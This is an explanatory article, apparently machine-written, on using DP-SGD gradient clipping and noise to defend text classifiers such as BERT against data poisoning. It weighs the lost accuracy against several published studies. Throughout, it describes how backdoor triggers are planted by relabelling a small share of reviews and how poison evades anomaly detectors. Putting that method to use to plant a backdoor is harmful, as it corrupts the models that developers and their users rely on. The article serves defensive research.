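# Defending Text Models Against Training-Data Poisoning with Gradient Clipping and Noise, and What It Costs in Accuracy

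## Backdoors in text classifiers and how private training changes gradients

In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters training examples so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. One common aim is a backdoor, a learned rule that makes the model give the attacker's chosen output when a trigger is present and behave normally otherwise. In text, the trigger is usually a word or short phrase. A spam filter with a backdoor would stop ordinary spam but let through any message that contained the trigger phrase. Text classifiers are exposed to this attack because developers train them on reviews, posts and messages from strangers, often in quantities that nobody reads through.

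Many defences search the training set for poisoned examples, so they need some idea of what such examples look like. Another defence, differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), comes from privacy research and needs no description of the attack. It limits how far any one example can move the model and adds random noise to each update. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) adapted the algorithm to neural networks to keep models from revealing their training records. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2020) proposed using it against poisoning, and *Mitigating Data Poisoning in Text Classification with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to text. Because DP-SGD also limits the influence of clean examples, it can reduce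 accuracy.

### How a text classifier learns

A text classifier assigns a passage to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. The simplest kind, logistic regression, turns a review into a few numbers called features, such as the count of favourable words. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and converts the total into a probability ŷ that the review is positive. The weights and the bias are the model's parameters. BERT, a language model that Xu and colleagues fine-tuned as a classifier, has 109 million parameters but learns in the same basic way.

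That procedure is gradient descent. A loss function measures how far the model's answer ŷ is from the label y, which is 1 for positive and 0 for negative. The gradient of the loss is a vector with one entry per parameter, and it points in the direction where the loss rises fastest. Training moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction, and the learning rate η sets how far. For logistic regression, the gradient entry for a weight is (ŷ − y) multiplied by the corresponding feature.

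Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, work through a single training step on a positive review that contains three favourable words and two unfavourable ones. All parameters start at zero, so the predicted probability that the review is positive, ŷ, is 0.5. The gradient is (−1.5, −1.0, −0.5), and with a learning rate of 0.1 the two weights and the bias become 0.15, 0.1 and 0.05. The step wrongly raises the weight on unfavourable words, and training on later negative reviews has to lower it. Because single examples give such erratic steps, trainers usually average the gradients over a batch of examples and update the parameters once per batch.

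The factor (ŷ − y) matters for poisoning because it is large in size when the model gives the label a low probability. Suppose a partly trained model gives a negative review a 2% chance of being positive. With the correct label, the factor is 0.02. If an attacker has changed the label to positive, the factor is −0.98, so the gradient is 49 times as long and points the opposite way. At the first step, with every parameter at zero, both factors have size 0.5 and the two gradients are equally long, but the difference in length grows as the model learns the clean data.

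### Planting a backdoor

To plant a backdoor in a film-review classifier, an attacker takes a small number of genuine negative reviews, puts a fixed phrase in front of each, changes their labels to positive and adds them to the training set. The developer then trains as usual. Here negative is the base class, meaning the true class of the inputs the attacker wants misclassified, and positive is the target class.

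The gradient formula shows why so few examples are enough. Suppose the logistic regression model has one more feature, equal to 1 if the review contains the phrase and 0 if it does not. Every review with the phrase is poisoned and pushes this feature's weight up. Clean reviews contribute zero to the weight's gradient, so nothing pushes it back down. For a negative review with a weighted total of −4, the model gives a 1.8% chance of being positive. If training uses one review at a time with a learning rate of 0.1 and the other weights stay fixed, about 50 updates on poisoned copies raise the trigger's weight to 4. Above 4, the phrase outweighs everything else in the review, so the model classifies it as positive.

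A neural network has to learn a feature for the phrase during training. Dai and Chen (2019), in *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, found that it does so easily. They trained an LSTM, a network that reads text word by word, on 10,000 reviews from the film site IMDb. They inserted bland trigger sentences, such as "I watched this 3D movie", at random points in negative reviews and relabelled those reviews as positive. The table shows the percentage of 300 negative test reviews containing the trigger that the model classified as positive, averaged over five runs.

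| Poisoned reviews (share of training set) | 5-word trigger | 10-word trigger | 15-word trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (0.5%) | 57.5% | 72.6% | 78.4% |
| 100 (1%) | 82.0% | 90.3% | 95.5% |
| 200 (2%) | 96.8% | 98.2% | 98.3% |
| 500 (5%) | 98.6% | 99.7% | 99.4% |

The poisoned models classified between 83.5% and 84.4% of ordinary test reviews correctly, compared with 84.5% for a model that Dai and Chen trained on clean data. A developer who checked only this accuracy would have no reason to suspect poisoning. Xu and colleagues poisoned an even smaller share of the data, 100 reviews in a training set of 25,000, using the phrase "differential privacy" as the trigger.

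### What the attacker knows and wants

In Dai and Chen's black-box attack, the attacker fixes the phrase in advance, with some access to the training data but no knowledge of the model's structure or training algorithm. In a white-box attack, the attacker also has a model to work against and can use it to optimise the phrase. Xu and colleagues used a trained model's gradients to search for three words that sharply lower its accuracy on one class when placed in front of a review. For a simple model built on word vectors, all three words were "unfunny". For a convolutional network, they were "mindbogglingly, unengaging, tourneur". Words like these can already shift a clean model's prediction, whereas a neutral phrase gets its whole effect from the poisoned examples.

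An attacker can also optimise the poisoned examples instead of the trigger phrase. In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) used gradients to craft 50 examples that made a sentiment model frequently classify texts mentioning James Bond as positive. None of the examples contained the name, so searching the training data for it would have missed them. Such attacks are a major reason to use a defence that does not depend on recognising poisoned examples.

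Poisoning attacks can also be either indiscriminate or targeted. Indiscriminate poisoning lowers a model's overall accuracy, for instance by flipping the labels of many ordinary examples so that they contradict the clean ones. Targeted poisoning changes the model's answers on chosen inputs and leaves the others unchanged. A backdoor is targeted because the trigger determines which inputs are affected. The type of attack affects what a defence has to do, because indiscriminate poisoning conflicts with evidence in the clean data, while a backdoor adds a rule about a phrase that the clean data may provide no evidence about.

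### Measuring an attack and a defence

The attack success rate is the share of base-class test inputs containing the trigger that the model assigns to the target class. This rate overstates the attack's effect because the model would misclassify some of those inputs even without the trigger. Xu and colleagues therefore subtract the misclassification rate on the same inputs without the trigger to get the calibrated attack success rate. For example, if a model classifies 450 of 500 negative reviews as positive with the trigger phrase and 60 without it, the attack success rate is 90% and the calibrated rate is 78%. The calibrated rate can be negative if the phrase happens to help the model classify reviews correctly.

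Whether a study reports the attack success rate or the calibrated rate, it also has to report clean accuracy, the accuracy on ordinary test inputs without a trigger. If a defence damaged a model so badly that the model labelled every review positive, the attack success rate would be 100% and the calibrated rate would be zero. The calibrated rate would look like complete protection, but a clean accuracy of 50% on a balanced test set would show that the model was useless.

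### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a property of a randomised algorithm, in this case of the whole training process. An algorithm A satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two training sets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for any set S of possible trained models,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Under differential privacy, adding, removing or changing one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ, which practitioners set below one divided by the number of records. ε is called the privacy budget, and a smaller budget is stricter. In *How to DP-fy ML*, a practical guide from Google, Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023) regard an ε of at most 1 as strong protection, an ε of at most 10 as reasonable, and the formal guarantee above 10 as weak or absent.

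The definition was meant for privacy, but it applies regardless of who wrote a record or why, so it also covers malicious records. Suppose that without one poisoned review, training would produce a backdoored model once in a million runs. With ε = 1, adding the review can raise that probability to at most 2.7 in a million, plus δ. With ε = 10, the factor is about 22,000, and the bound is 2.2%, plus δ. These bounds are for a single record and weaken quickly when an attacker contributes many. As Xu and colleagues point out, the guarantee for the model's parameters also holds for its predictions, because nothing computed from a private model can weaken the guarantee without using the training data again.

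### One step of DP-SGD

DP-SGD obtains the property by changing how each batch updates the model. The trainer chooses a clipping norm c and a noise multiplier σ in advance. At each step the algorithm does the following:

1. It computes the gradient gᵢ of the loss for each example in the batch separately.
2. It clips each gradient, replacing gᵢ with gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖/c). A gradient longer than c shrinks to length c and keeps its direction. A shorter one stays as it is.
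3. It sums the clipped gradients.
4. It adds noise from the Gaussian distribution N(0, σ²c²I), which means an independent random number with standard deviation σc for every parameter.
5. It divides the result by the batch size.
6. It moves the parameters against this noisy average, by an amount that the learning rate sets.

*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), a paper on verifying private training, gives the step in the same form, so the algorithm has changed little in ten years.

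Private training must clip gradients individually before combining them, because privacy requires a limit on each example's contribution. Engineers often clip gradients simply to keep training stable, and Abadi and colleagues note that for this purpose they can usually clip the average. Clipping the average shortens the whole step but leaves each example's share of it unchanged. The noise is proportional to c because c is the most that any one example can contribute to the sum.

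Every training step uses some of the privacy budget, and an accounting method adds up the total. In an example from Abadi and colleagues, each batch holds 1% of the data, σ is 4, δ is 10⁻⁵ and training runs for 10,000 steps. Their method gives an ε of about 1.26.

### What clipping does to a poisoned gradient

Suppose that in a batch of 32 reviews, 31 clean gradients have length 1 and one poisoned gradient has length 8. The poisoned gradient then accounts for 8/39 of the total length, or 21%. A clipping norm of 4 reduces its share to 4/35, or 11%. A clipping norm of 1 makes it the same length as the others, which reduces its share to 1/32, or 3%, and leaves the clean gradients unchanged.

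Lowering c further does not reduce the share. With c = 0.1, each of the 32 gradients shrinks to length 0.1, their lengths total 3.2, and the poison still contributes 3% of that. Only the step size changes, to a tenth of what it was, and a trainer could undo this exactly by multiplying the learning rate by ten. Ponomareva and colleagues explain that once clipping affects every gradient, dividing c by some number and multiplying the learning rate by the same number gives the same step, including the noise. *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* (2022) removes the step size's dependence on c by building c into the learning rate.

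The exchange between c and the learning rate holds for plain gradient descent. Adaptive optimisers such as Adam rescale each step according to the size of recent gradients, and *Automatic Clipping* (2022) proves that the threshold cancels out under these optimisers for a related form of clipping, which rescales every gradient to the threshold. A very small c may therefore slow learning greatly under one optimiser and barely change its speed under another. Interpreting a report that a tiny clipping norm stopped a backdoor requires knowing which optimiser the experimenters used and whether they raised the learning rate to compensate.

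These sums add the gradients' lengths without accounting for their directions. Clean gradients partly cancel one another, and they may contribute nothing in the direction that strengthens the trigger, as in the logistic regression example. Poisoned gradients with a 3% share of the sum can then still account for all the movement in that direction. Clipping slows the growth of the trigger's weight but does not reverse it.

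Clipping also limits each example's gradient separately, so the shares of several poisoned reviews in a batch add up. If four of the 32 reviews are poisoned, they make up 53% of the total gradient length before clipping and 12.5% after clipping to c = 1, four times the share a single poisoned review would have after clipping. This would be rare in Xu and colleagues' film-review experiment, where 100 poisoned reviews among 25,000 average about one poisoned review per eight batches of 32. A sarcastic review with a correct label can also surprise the model and produce a gradient of length 8. Clipping shortens that gradient just as much, which is one way the defence can reduce accuracy.

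### What the noise does

The size of the noise depends on whether it is measured per parameter or across the whole update. For example, BERT has 109 million parameters. With a batch of 32 and a noise multiplier of 0.01, each parameter receives random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01c, where c is the clipping threshold. The length of the whole noise vector is this figure multiplied by the square root of the number of parameters, which is about 10,440, so the vector is about 104c long. The 32 clipped gradients add up to a length of at most 32c, and only if they all point the same way, so the update is mostly noise when measured by length.

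In any single direction, though, the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.01c, so a poisoned gradient clipped to length c is a hundred times as large in its own direction. The noise also stays smaller over the course of training, because random steps largely cancel while consistent ones accumulate. One pass through 25,000 reviews takes about 781 batches, over which the noise in a given direction builds up to about 0.28c. If 100 poisoned gradients all pointed the same way, they would add up to 100c.

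If noise this weak stops a backdoor, it would have to work indirectly, through the random drift of millions of other parameters or by disturbing training in general, because it can hardly hide the poisoned gradients. At σ = 1, the noise in every direction is as large as the most that one example can contribute to a step, which is the kind of masking that privacy requires. The total length of the noise is about 10,440c, far more than the summed gradients of a batch of 32 can reach. Ponomareva and colleagues recommend much larger batches for private training, because the noise does not grow with the batch and averaging over more examples reduces it.

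### Clipping and noise without a privacy guarantee

A noise multiplier of 0.01 gives no meaningful privacy. Adding or removing one record can shift the noisy sum by the clipping threshold c, which is a hundred standard deviations of the noise, so anyone who saw the sum and knew the other records could tell whether that record was in the batch. For a single step, the smallest valid ε at any small δ is above 5,000. Clipping without noise gives no finite ε.

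A defender against poisoning can still use settings that provide little or no privacy. A privacy guarantee has to hold against an observer who knows every record but one and needs to answer only one yes-or-no question about that record, whereas a defender only needs to keep the model from learning the trigger well enough to act on it. Hong and colleagues therefore set privacy aside and looked for settings that weakened attacks with little loss of accuracy. Similarly, Ponomareva and colleagues cite an experiment in which a language model memorised markedly less of its training data under DP-SGD even with an ε of 10⁹, which is too large to give a meaningful privacy guarantee.

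With ε in the thousands, the mathematical proof no longer rules out any attack, so the case for the defence rests on experiments, which cover only the attacks that someone has tried. The value of ε also does not measure how strong the defence is at a given setting, because it depends on the noise multiplier, the sampling rate and the number of steps, but not on the clipping norm. Lowering the clipping norm c from 4 to 1 in the batch above cuts the poison's share from 11% to 3% without changing ε.

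## Gradient shaping on images and purchase records

Hong and colleagues observed that each earlier defence worked against only some attacks. RONI, for example, discards training examples that lower a model's accuracy, which stops some indiscriminate attacks but misses targeted ones, whose poison leaves overall accuracy intact. The group therefore looked for something that all poisoning has in common. An attacker who controls only the training data can influence a model only through the gradients those data produce, so the group measured how poisoned gradients differ from clean ones.

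### How poisoned gradients differ from clean ones

Hong and colleagues describe two ways poison works. In feature collision, poisoned examples contradict clean ones, for example because their labels are flipped. In feature insertion, the model learns a feature from the poison that it would not learn from the clean data, such as a trigger phrase. Indiscriminate attacks rely on collision, backdoors rely on insertion, and some targeted attacks combine the two.

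The group took its measurements on FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. To produce collisions, they overlaid coats on pictures of dresses, kept the label "dress" and added 100 of them to 10,800 clean pictures of dresses and coats. They then trained a logistic regression model and compared the average poisoned and clean gradients in each epoch, or pass through the data. The poisoned gradient was longer, and its cosine similarity to the clean gradient was negative (1 means two vectors point in the same direction and −1 means they point in opposite directions). The difference in length was even larger in a small neural network that had already learned the clean pictures, because its clean gradients were short.

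For feature insertion, the group pasted a white square into the corner of 1% of the pictures, labelled them all "coat" and continued training the network with these pictures added. At first the poisoned gradients were again much longer than the clean ones, but the difference faded over the 20 epochs. By the end, the ratio of the lengths and the cosine similarity had both moved towards zero. Once a model has learned to predict "coat" for pictures with the square, it makes almost no error on the poisoned pictures, so their gradients shrink. Clipping can therefore hinder a backdoor only while the model is still learning it.

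That period may be short. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) tracked nine backdoor attacks on images and found that the loss on poisoned examples fell much faster than the loss on clean ones in the first few epochs. *COLLIDER* (2022) confirmed that poisoned gradients tend to be longer after three epochs. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a comparison of many attacks and defences, also found longer gradients on poisoned images, but these gradients shortened as the number of poisoned images grew, probably because the model learned the trigger more easily. Hong and colleagues had expected stronger poison to widen the gap between poisoned and clean gradients. If more poisoned images narrow it instead, clipping has less to remove from larger attacks.

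Comparing averages may also exaggerate how much clipping can do. Clean gradients point in many directions and partly cancel when averaged, but near-identical poisoned examples have similar gradients, which don't cancel. The average poisoned gradient can therefore be longer than the average clean one even if all the individual gradients have the same length. Clipping would not remove that difference, because it acts only on individual gradients.

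### A defence that does not look for poison

Hong and colleagues concluded from these measurements that a general defence should limit the length of gradients and reduce the differences in their direction. They used the term "gradient shaping" for any training rule that does both.

The alternative is to find the poisoned examples and delete them, but an attacker can make them look ordinary. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) describes attacks designed to evade five kinds of anomaly detector. Some detectors discard examples that lie far from their neighbours, so the attacks placed poisoned examples close together. Others discard high-loss examples, so the attacks used examples the poisoned model would fit well. Adding 3% poisoned data raised a linear classifier's error on IMDb film reviews from 12% to 29%.

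Hong and colleagues used DP-SGD as a ready-made form of gradient shaping. Clipping meets the length requirement directly but leaves each gradient's direction unchanged. Only the noise can obscure differences in direction, and it disturbs clean gradients as much as poisoned ones. The researchers varied the clipping norm and the noise multiplier separately.

### Attacks on overall accuracy

Hong and colleagues measured damage by the relative accuracy drop, which is the loss of accuracy divided by the clean model's accuracy. If accuracy falls from 80% to 72%, the drop is 0.1. It measures the harm from the poison in the tests of indiscriminate attacks, so a good defence makes it smaller there. In the tests of targeted attacks, it mainly measures the accuracy lost to the defence itself.

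The first attack flipped the labels of randomly chosen pictures of dresses and coats. At the highest dose, the group added 4,320 poisoned pictures to the 10,800 clean ones, an increase of 40%. They trained logistic regression models for 40 epochs with Adam and with its differentially private version, DP-Adam. The relative accuracy drop was 0.028 without the defence and 0.011 with a clipping norm of 4. Clipping norms of 1 and 0.1 did no better, and adding noise made the result worse.

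Clipping more than halved the damage, but the damage was small to begin with. The model was about 80% accurate, and poisoning lowered its accuracy by roughly two percentage points without clipping and one with it. The undefended model reproduced fewer than 30% of the flipped labels during training, so the clean majority of examples already outweighed the poisoned ones. Clipping also changed the gradients less than the theory might suggest, reducing the average ratio of poisoned to clean gradient length only from 2.53 to 2.22.

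The second attack came from *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017). The algorithm repeatedly finds the permitted example on which the current model has the highest loss, adds it to the poison, and updates the model on the clean data and that example. On IMDb reviews, adding 3% poisoned data raised a linear classifier's error from 12% to 23%, even though the defender removed outliers.

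DP-Adam gave no protection against this attack in Hong and colleagues' tests. With 40% poison, the relative accuracy drop was 0.178 without the defence. Clipping norms between 4 and 8 did not reduce the drop, a norm of 2 raised it to 0.217, and adding noise did not help.

The repetitiveness of the poison helps explain the failure. Of the 4,320 poisoned pictures, 3,970 were copies of one picture of a coat, and the other 350 were copies of two pictures of dresses. A random batch of 300 would contain about 79 copies of the coat. Their gradients are identical, so they add up in full after clipping, while the gradients of varied clean pictures partly cancel. During training, the model gave over 90% of the poisoned pictures the attacker's label and classified less than 80% of the clean pictures correctly.

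Hong and colleagues call the attack strong but unrealistic, and a defender could indeed delete exact copies. But repetition can work in other attacks too. Koh and colleagues proved that for two-class logistic regression and support vector machines, another kind of linear classifier, poison concentrated on two distinct points can do as much harm as poison spread over many. They also warn that regularisation, which likewise reduces the effect of any single example, can make a model more vulnerable by making it less able to fit the few poisoned points. A similar effect may explain the worse result at a clipping norm of 2.

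Neural networks can be vulnerable to indiscriminate attacks under DP-SGD as well. In *Preventing Unauthorized Use of Proprietary Data* (2021), small changes to training images lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs in ten classes, even when the experimenters trained with Hong and colleagues' defence. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) tested several defences, including DP-SGD, against another such attack, and none restored accuracy to the level of a model trained on clean data.

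### A single poisoned example

The targeted attack in Hong and colleagues' tests came from *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018). It uses no trigger. The attacker picks a test input for the model to misclassify, takes an example from the class they want it assigned to, and alters that example slightly until the model represents the two almost identically. The altered example keeps its correct label, so a person checking the data would notice nothing wrong. A model trained on the altered example tends to give the chosen input the same label.

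The group trained each model on clean data for 100 epochs, then for 50 more with the poison included. They attacked 100 test inputs and prepared poison for each from up to 100 candidate examples. An attack counted as successful if any one of the poisoned examples caused the misclassification at any epoch without a relative accuracy drop above 0.05. This test is demanding for the defence because the attacker has many tries and needs only one to work.

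The Purchase-100 dataset contains shopping records for 100 popular items and groups customers into 100 buying styles. With a logistic regression model, a clipping norm of 0.1 reduced the attack's success rate from 46.58% to 9.33%, with a relative accuracy drop below 0.1. A looser norm of 4 with a noise multiplier of 0.01 reduced it to 8.97%. These percentages match seven successes in 75 attempts and seven in 78, so the two settings protected the model equally well. On FashionMNIST, a clipping norm of 1 cut the success rate to 1.33% with a relative accuracy drop of 0.04, and a norm of 2 with a noise multiplier of 0.8 cut it to zero.

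CIFAR-10 was harder. For a convolutional network, a clipping norm of 0.1 reduced the attack's success rate from 50% to 21%, but the relative accuracy drop was 0.48, or almost half. With a noise multiplier of 0.4, the success rate was again about 21%, but the relative accuracy drop was only 0.15. Noise alone seems unlikely to have restored accuracy, so the noisy run may have used a larger clipping norm. The group also kept this network's learning rate at 0.02 for every clipping norm instead of raising it to make up for shorter steps, so some of the accuracy may have been lost because the model had not finished learning.

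The gradients changed as the theory predicts. For one Purchase-100 input, the attack succeeded under ordinary training, where the poisoned gradient was on average 7.46 times as long as the clean one. The attack failed under DP-SGD with a clipping norm of 4 and a noise multiplier of 0.1, where the poisoned gradient was on average 1.14 times as long.

### Why several poisoned examples defeat clipping

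When Hong and colleagues let the attacker use more than one poisoned record, clipping no longer prevented the attack. On Purchase-100 with logistic regression, the success rate stayed above 94% at every clipping norm. Reducing the norm from 8 to 0.1 only raised the average number of poisoned records the attacker needed, from 1.08 to 5.43. The relative accuracy drop was small, at 0.011, but norms below 0.1 brought no further benefit.

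Hong and colleagues attribute the attack's success to poisoned records that share a batch, but this would have been uncommon in their experiment. With 10,000 records in batches of 100, the chance that any two of five poisoned records share a batch in a given epoch is only about 10%. The records don't need to share a batch, because the model keeps the effect of each update. Over one epoch, five records can move the model by up to five times the clipping norm (multiplied by the learning rate and divided by the batch size), whether or not they share a batch. If clipping cuts each record's effect to a fifth, the attacker can compensate by using five times as many records.

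This result is discouraging for defense against text backdoors, because five poisoned records are far fewer than the 100 reviews in Xu and colleagues' experiment. They still reported strong protection, so a cap on each example cannot fully explain their results.

Strong noise stopped most attacks that used several poisoned records, but the models lost more than half their accuracy. With a clipping norm of 4 and a noise multiplier of 0.4, the success rate against logistic regression fell to 7.14%, and the attacker needed 27.5 records on average. The model lost about three quarters of its accuracy (a relative drop of 0.748). For a small neural network, a noise multiplier of 1 reduced the success rate to zero, with a relative accuracy drop of 0.612.

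Hong and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to the constant size of the noise. Clean gradients shrink as the model learns, so noise that was tolerable early in training later obscures them. They suggest scaling the noise to the average gradient length of the previous epoch, which an attacker could influence only by controlling much of the data. The method would no longer provide a privacy guarantee, however, and they left it for future work.

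### Retraining an existing model

Developers often start from a model that someone else trained and continue training it on their own data. Hong and colleagues therefore tested private training in only one of these two phases, with the poison added in the second. They used logistic regression on Purchase-100 and DP-Adam with a clipping norm of 4 and a noise multiplier of 0.01.

| First phase | Second phase | Success with one poisoned record | Success with several | Average number needed |
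|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 46.58% | 100% | 1.79 |
| Ordinary | Private | 17.81% | 61.64% | 2.47 |
| Private | Ordinary | 16.67% | 100% | 3.47 |

The setting in the middle row is closest to fine-tuning a public language model on reviews from strangers. With one poisoned record, private retraining cut the number of successful attacks by more than half, though nearly 18% of attacks still worked. Most attacks succeeded when there were several poisoned records.

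Private training in the first phase gave about the same protection against a single poisoned record, even though the defender used ordinary training once the poison arrived. To find out why, Hong and colleagues trained small networks on 700 artificial two-dimensional points. The privately trained network was more confident about points near its decision boundary, and they infer that an attacker has to change such a model more before it misclassifies the chosen input. The evidence for this explanation is thin, and attacks with several poisoned records still succeeded every time.

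### Triggers and newer attacks on images

Hong and colleagues measured the gradients of pictures with a white square but did not test whether DP-SGD stops a trigger backdoor. They ran no experiments on text.

Razmi, Lou and Xiong (2023), in *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?*, ran that test on images. They put a small patch on half of the training images in one CIFAR-10 class, about 2,500 of the dataset's 50,000 training images, and changed their labels. They then trained only the final layers of a network pretrained on another image dataset, ImageNet. Without a defence, clean accuracy was 91.24% and the attack success rate was 98.1%. Increasing the noise in DP-SGD lowered both figures.

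When the attacker patched only 10% of the class, or about 500 images, DP-SGD with ε = 2 kept the attack success rate to at most 1%, with a clean accuracy of 88.67%. At a fixed ε of 1, the success rate rose with the number of patched images, which is consistent with the argument about several poisoned records. Razmi and colleagues also found that the best clipping norm depended on the optimiser and the learning rate. They suspect that with heavy noise, a low learning rate and a small norm, the model barely learned the ordinary images but still learned the patch because it was conspicuous and repetitive. Stricter clipping can therefore reduce accuracy without removing the backdoor.

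Protecting models trained from scratch against newer clean-label attacks has required a large loss of accuracy. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) alter training images so that their gradients align with the gradient that would make the model misclassify a chosen image. Such poison is hard to counter by evening out gradient lengths, because it works through gradient direction. On CIFAR-10, with 1% of the images poisoned, they found that reducing the attack's success rate below 15% lowered validation accuracy by more than 20%.

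*Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues, 2020) tested the same attack at two noise levels. The lower level reduced the attack's success rate only from 90% to 77%, and accuracy fell from 92.08% to 91.33%. The higher level reduced the success rate to 1%, provided the attacker had not prepared for the defence, but accuracy fell to 81.62%.

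DP-SGD reduced accuracy much less when the model started from pretrained features. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024), in *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning*, tested it with ε = 1 on CIFAR-10, with up to 500 poisoned images among 50,000. Their δ of 0.05 was far too large for a useful privacy guarantee. For networks trained from scratch, the success rate of *Witches' Brew* fell from 65% to 4%, and that of Sleeper Agent, a backdoor attack with correctly labelled poison, fell from 35% to 5%. Accuracy fell from about 92% to 76.0% and 74.8% respectively. When they fine-tuned a pretrained network instead, DP-SGD reduced the success rate of the Bullseye Polytope attack from 100% to 7% with no loss of accuracy. Text classifiers built on BERT also start from pretrained features, so a small loss of accuracy is plausible for them too, although fine-tuning all of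 BERT adds noise to far more of the model than training a few final layers does.

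## Clipping and noise in text classifiers

Ordinary film reviews do not associate the phrase "differential privacy" with praise. If a poisoned review opens with that phrase, criticises the film and is labelled "positive", the label is so unlikely that the review produces a large gradient. Xu and colleagues based their defence on this reasoning, and expected that limiting gradients would hinder learning the link between the trigger phrase and the label much more than it hindered ordinary learning.

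The group judged the idea by its results and did not measure the gradients, but later work on language models partly supports it. In *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, Thota and Nilizadeh (2026) fine-tuned summarisation models on data that included manipulated summaries. They then estimated each training example's influence, meaning how much the model's loss on clean documents would change if that example were given more weight in training. Poisoned examples tended to have unusually high influence, which they attribute to the large parameter updates that learning a false pattern requires.

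*GradSentry* (2026) reports that during language model fine-tuning, a poisoned example's gradient for the output layer is spread fairly evenly over many independent directions, while a clean example's gradient is concentrated in a few. Clipping cannot remove this difference because it multiplies the whole gradient by a single number.

### Nine attacks with a neutral phrase

Xu and colleagues used three datasets that differ greatly in size and in the length of their texts.

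| Dataset | Task | Average length | Training texts | Poisoned texts | Base class → target class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Film reviews, 2 classes | 292 words | 25,000 | 100 (0.4%) | Negative → positive |
| DBPedia | Encyclopedia entries, 14 topics | 67 words | 560,000 | 500 (0.09%) | Company → educational institution |
| TREC | Factual questions, 6 answer types | 11 words | 5,452 | 25 (0.5%) | Location → number |

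The experiments used three kinds of classifier, each trained on every dataset. The simplest averages the vectors that represent a text's words and classifies the average. The second is a convolutional network, which applies learned filters to short sequences of words. The third is BERT, which is far larger than the other two, which have 2.7 million and 4.3 million parameters.

For the black-box attack, the group added the trigger phrase "differential privacy" to the start of the poisoned texts. The procedure follows *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (2020), which used rare strings such as "cf" as triggers.

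The group then tested clipping and noise separately. They lowered the clipping norm c from 1 to 10⁻⁷ by factors of ten, and raised the noise multiplier σ from 0 to 1 over eight values. The results at c = 1 are almost identical to those at σ = 0, and the paper treats both as the results of standard training. The table below shows, for each dataset and model, the setting that brought the calibrated attack success rate under 5% with the smallest loss of accuracy.

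| Dataset and model | Undefended accuracy | Undefended attack success | Setting | Defended accuracy | Defended attack success | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, averaged embeddings | 87.8% | 38.6% | c = 10⁻⁶ | 82.7% | 1.3% | 5.1 |
| IMDb, convolutional | 88.0% | 88.3% | σ = 0.05 | 84.2% | 4.9% | 3.8 |
| IMDb, BERT | 88.2% | 90.7% | σ = 0.01 | 86.4% | 4.3% | 1.8 |
| DBPedia, averaged embeddings | 98.4% | 90.9% | σ = 0.005 | 97.1% | 1.4% | 1.3 |
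| DBPedia, convolutional | 98.4% | 95.0% | c = 10⁻⁵ | 98.5% | 0.2% | −0.1 (gain) |
| DBPedia, BERT | 95.6% | 75.1% | c = 10⁻⁵ | 99.2% | −0.2% | −3.6 (gain) |
| TREC, averaged embeddings | 86.8% | 98.7% | σ = 0.5 | 59.6% | 1.2% | 27.2 |
| TREC, convolutional | 91.0% | 98.7% | σ = 0.1 | 42.0% | 0.0% | 49.0 |
| TREC, BERT | 95.8% | 100.0% | σ = 1 | 40.4% | 0.0% | 55.4 |

Xu and colleagues state that in six of the nine cases, attack success fell below 5% while accuracy dropped by less than 5%. In their figures, only five cases meet both conditions, and the sixth, averaged embeddings on IMDb, lost 5.1 points of accuracy. The differences between datasets matter more. The defence worked with a modest loss of accuracy on IMDb and almost none on DBPedia, but on TREC it stopped the attack only by ruining the classifier.

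On IMDb, BERT lost less accuracy than the convolutional network, which lost less than the averaged embeddings. This fits the results on images, where DP-SGD reduced accuracy less in models that started from pretrained features. But BERT's gain of 3.6 points on DBPedia is probably misleading. Very light clipping (c = 0.1) gave BERT 99.0% accuracy and very light noise (σ = 0.001) gave it 99.2%, and neither weakened the attack, so the undefended run at 95.6% looks unusually poor. The defended model scored 0.2 points below BERT's best result on this dataset, 99.4%.

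The paper's text also highlights the convolutional network on DBPedia, reporting that a clipping norm of 10⁻⁴ cut attack success from 94.9% to 0.8% and lowered accuracy by 0.5 points. In the appendix, however, attack success at that norm is 98.8%, and it falls to 0.2% only at 10⁻⁵. The defence therefore worked, but a reader who used the norm given in the text would have had no protection.

The calibrated rate makes the successes look somewhat better than they are because it leaves out errors that would happen without the trigger. With averaged embeddings on IMDb, the defended model misclassifies about 17% of ordinary test reviews. If those errors are spread evenly over both classes, about 17% of negative reviews pass as positive without the trigger phrase and nearly 19% with it. The backdoor has almost disappeared, but negative reviews containing the phrase still pass as positive more often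 than the undefended model misclassifies ordinary reviews, which it does about 12% of the time.

Second, the group gives one figure for each setting, without showing how much it varies between training runs. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and tested 15 of the defences on images. When they repeated one experiment ten times, clean accuracy stayed stable for most defences, but attack success fluctuated widely for more than half. If text models behave similarly, figures close to the 5% line, such as 4.9% for the convolutional network on IMDb, could fall on either side of it in another run.

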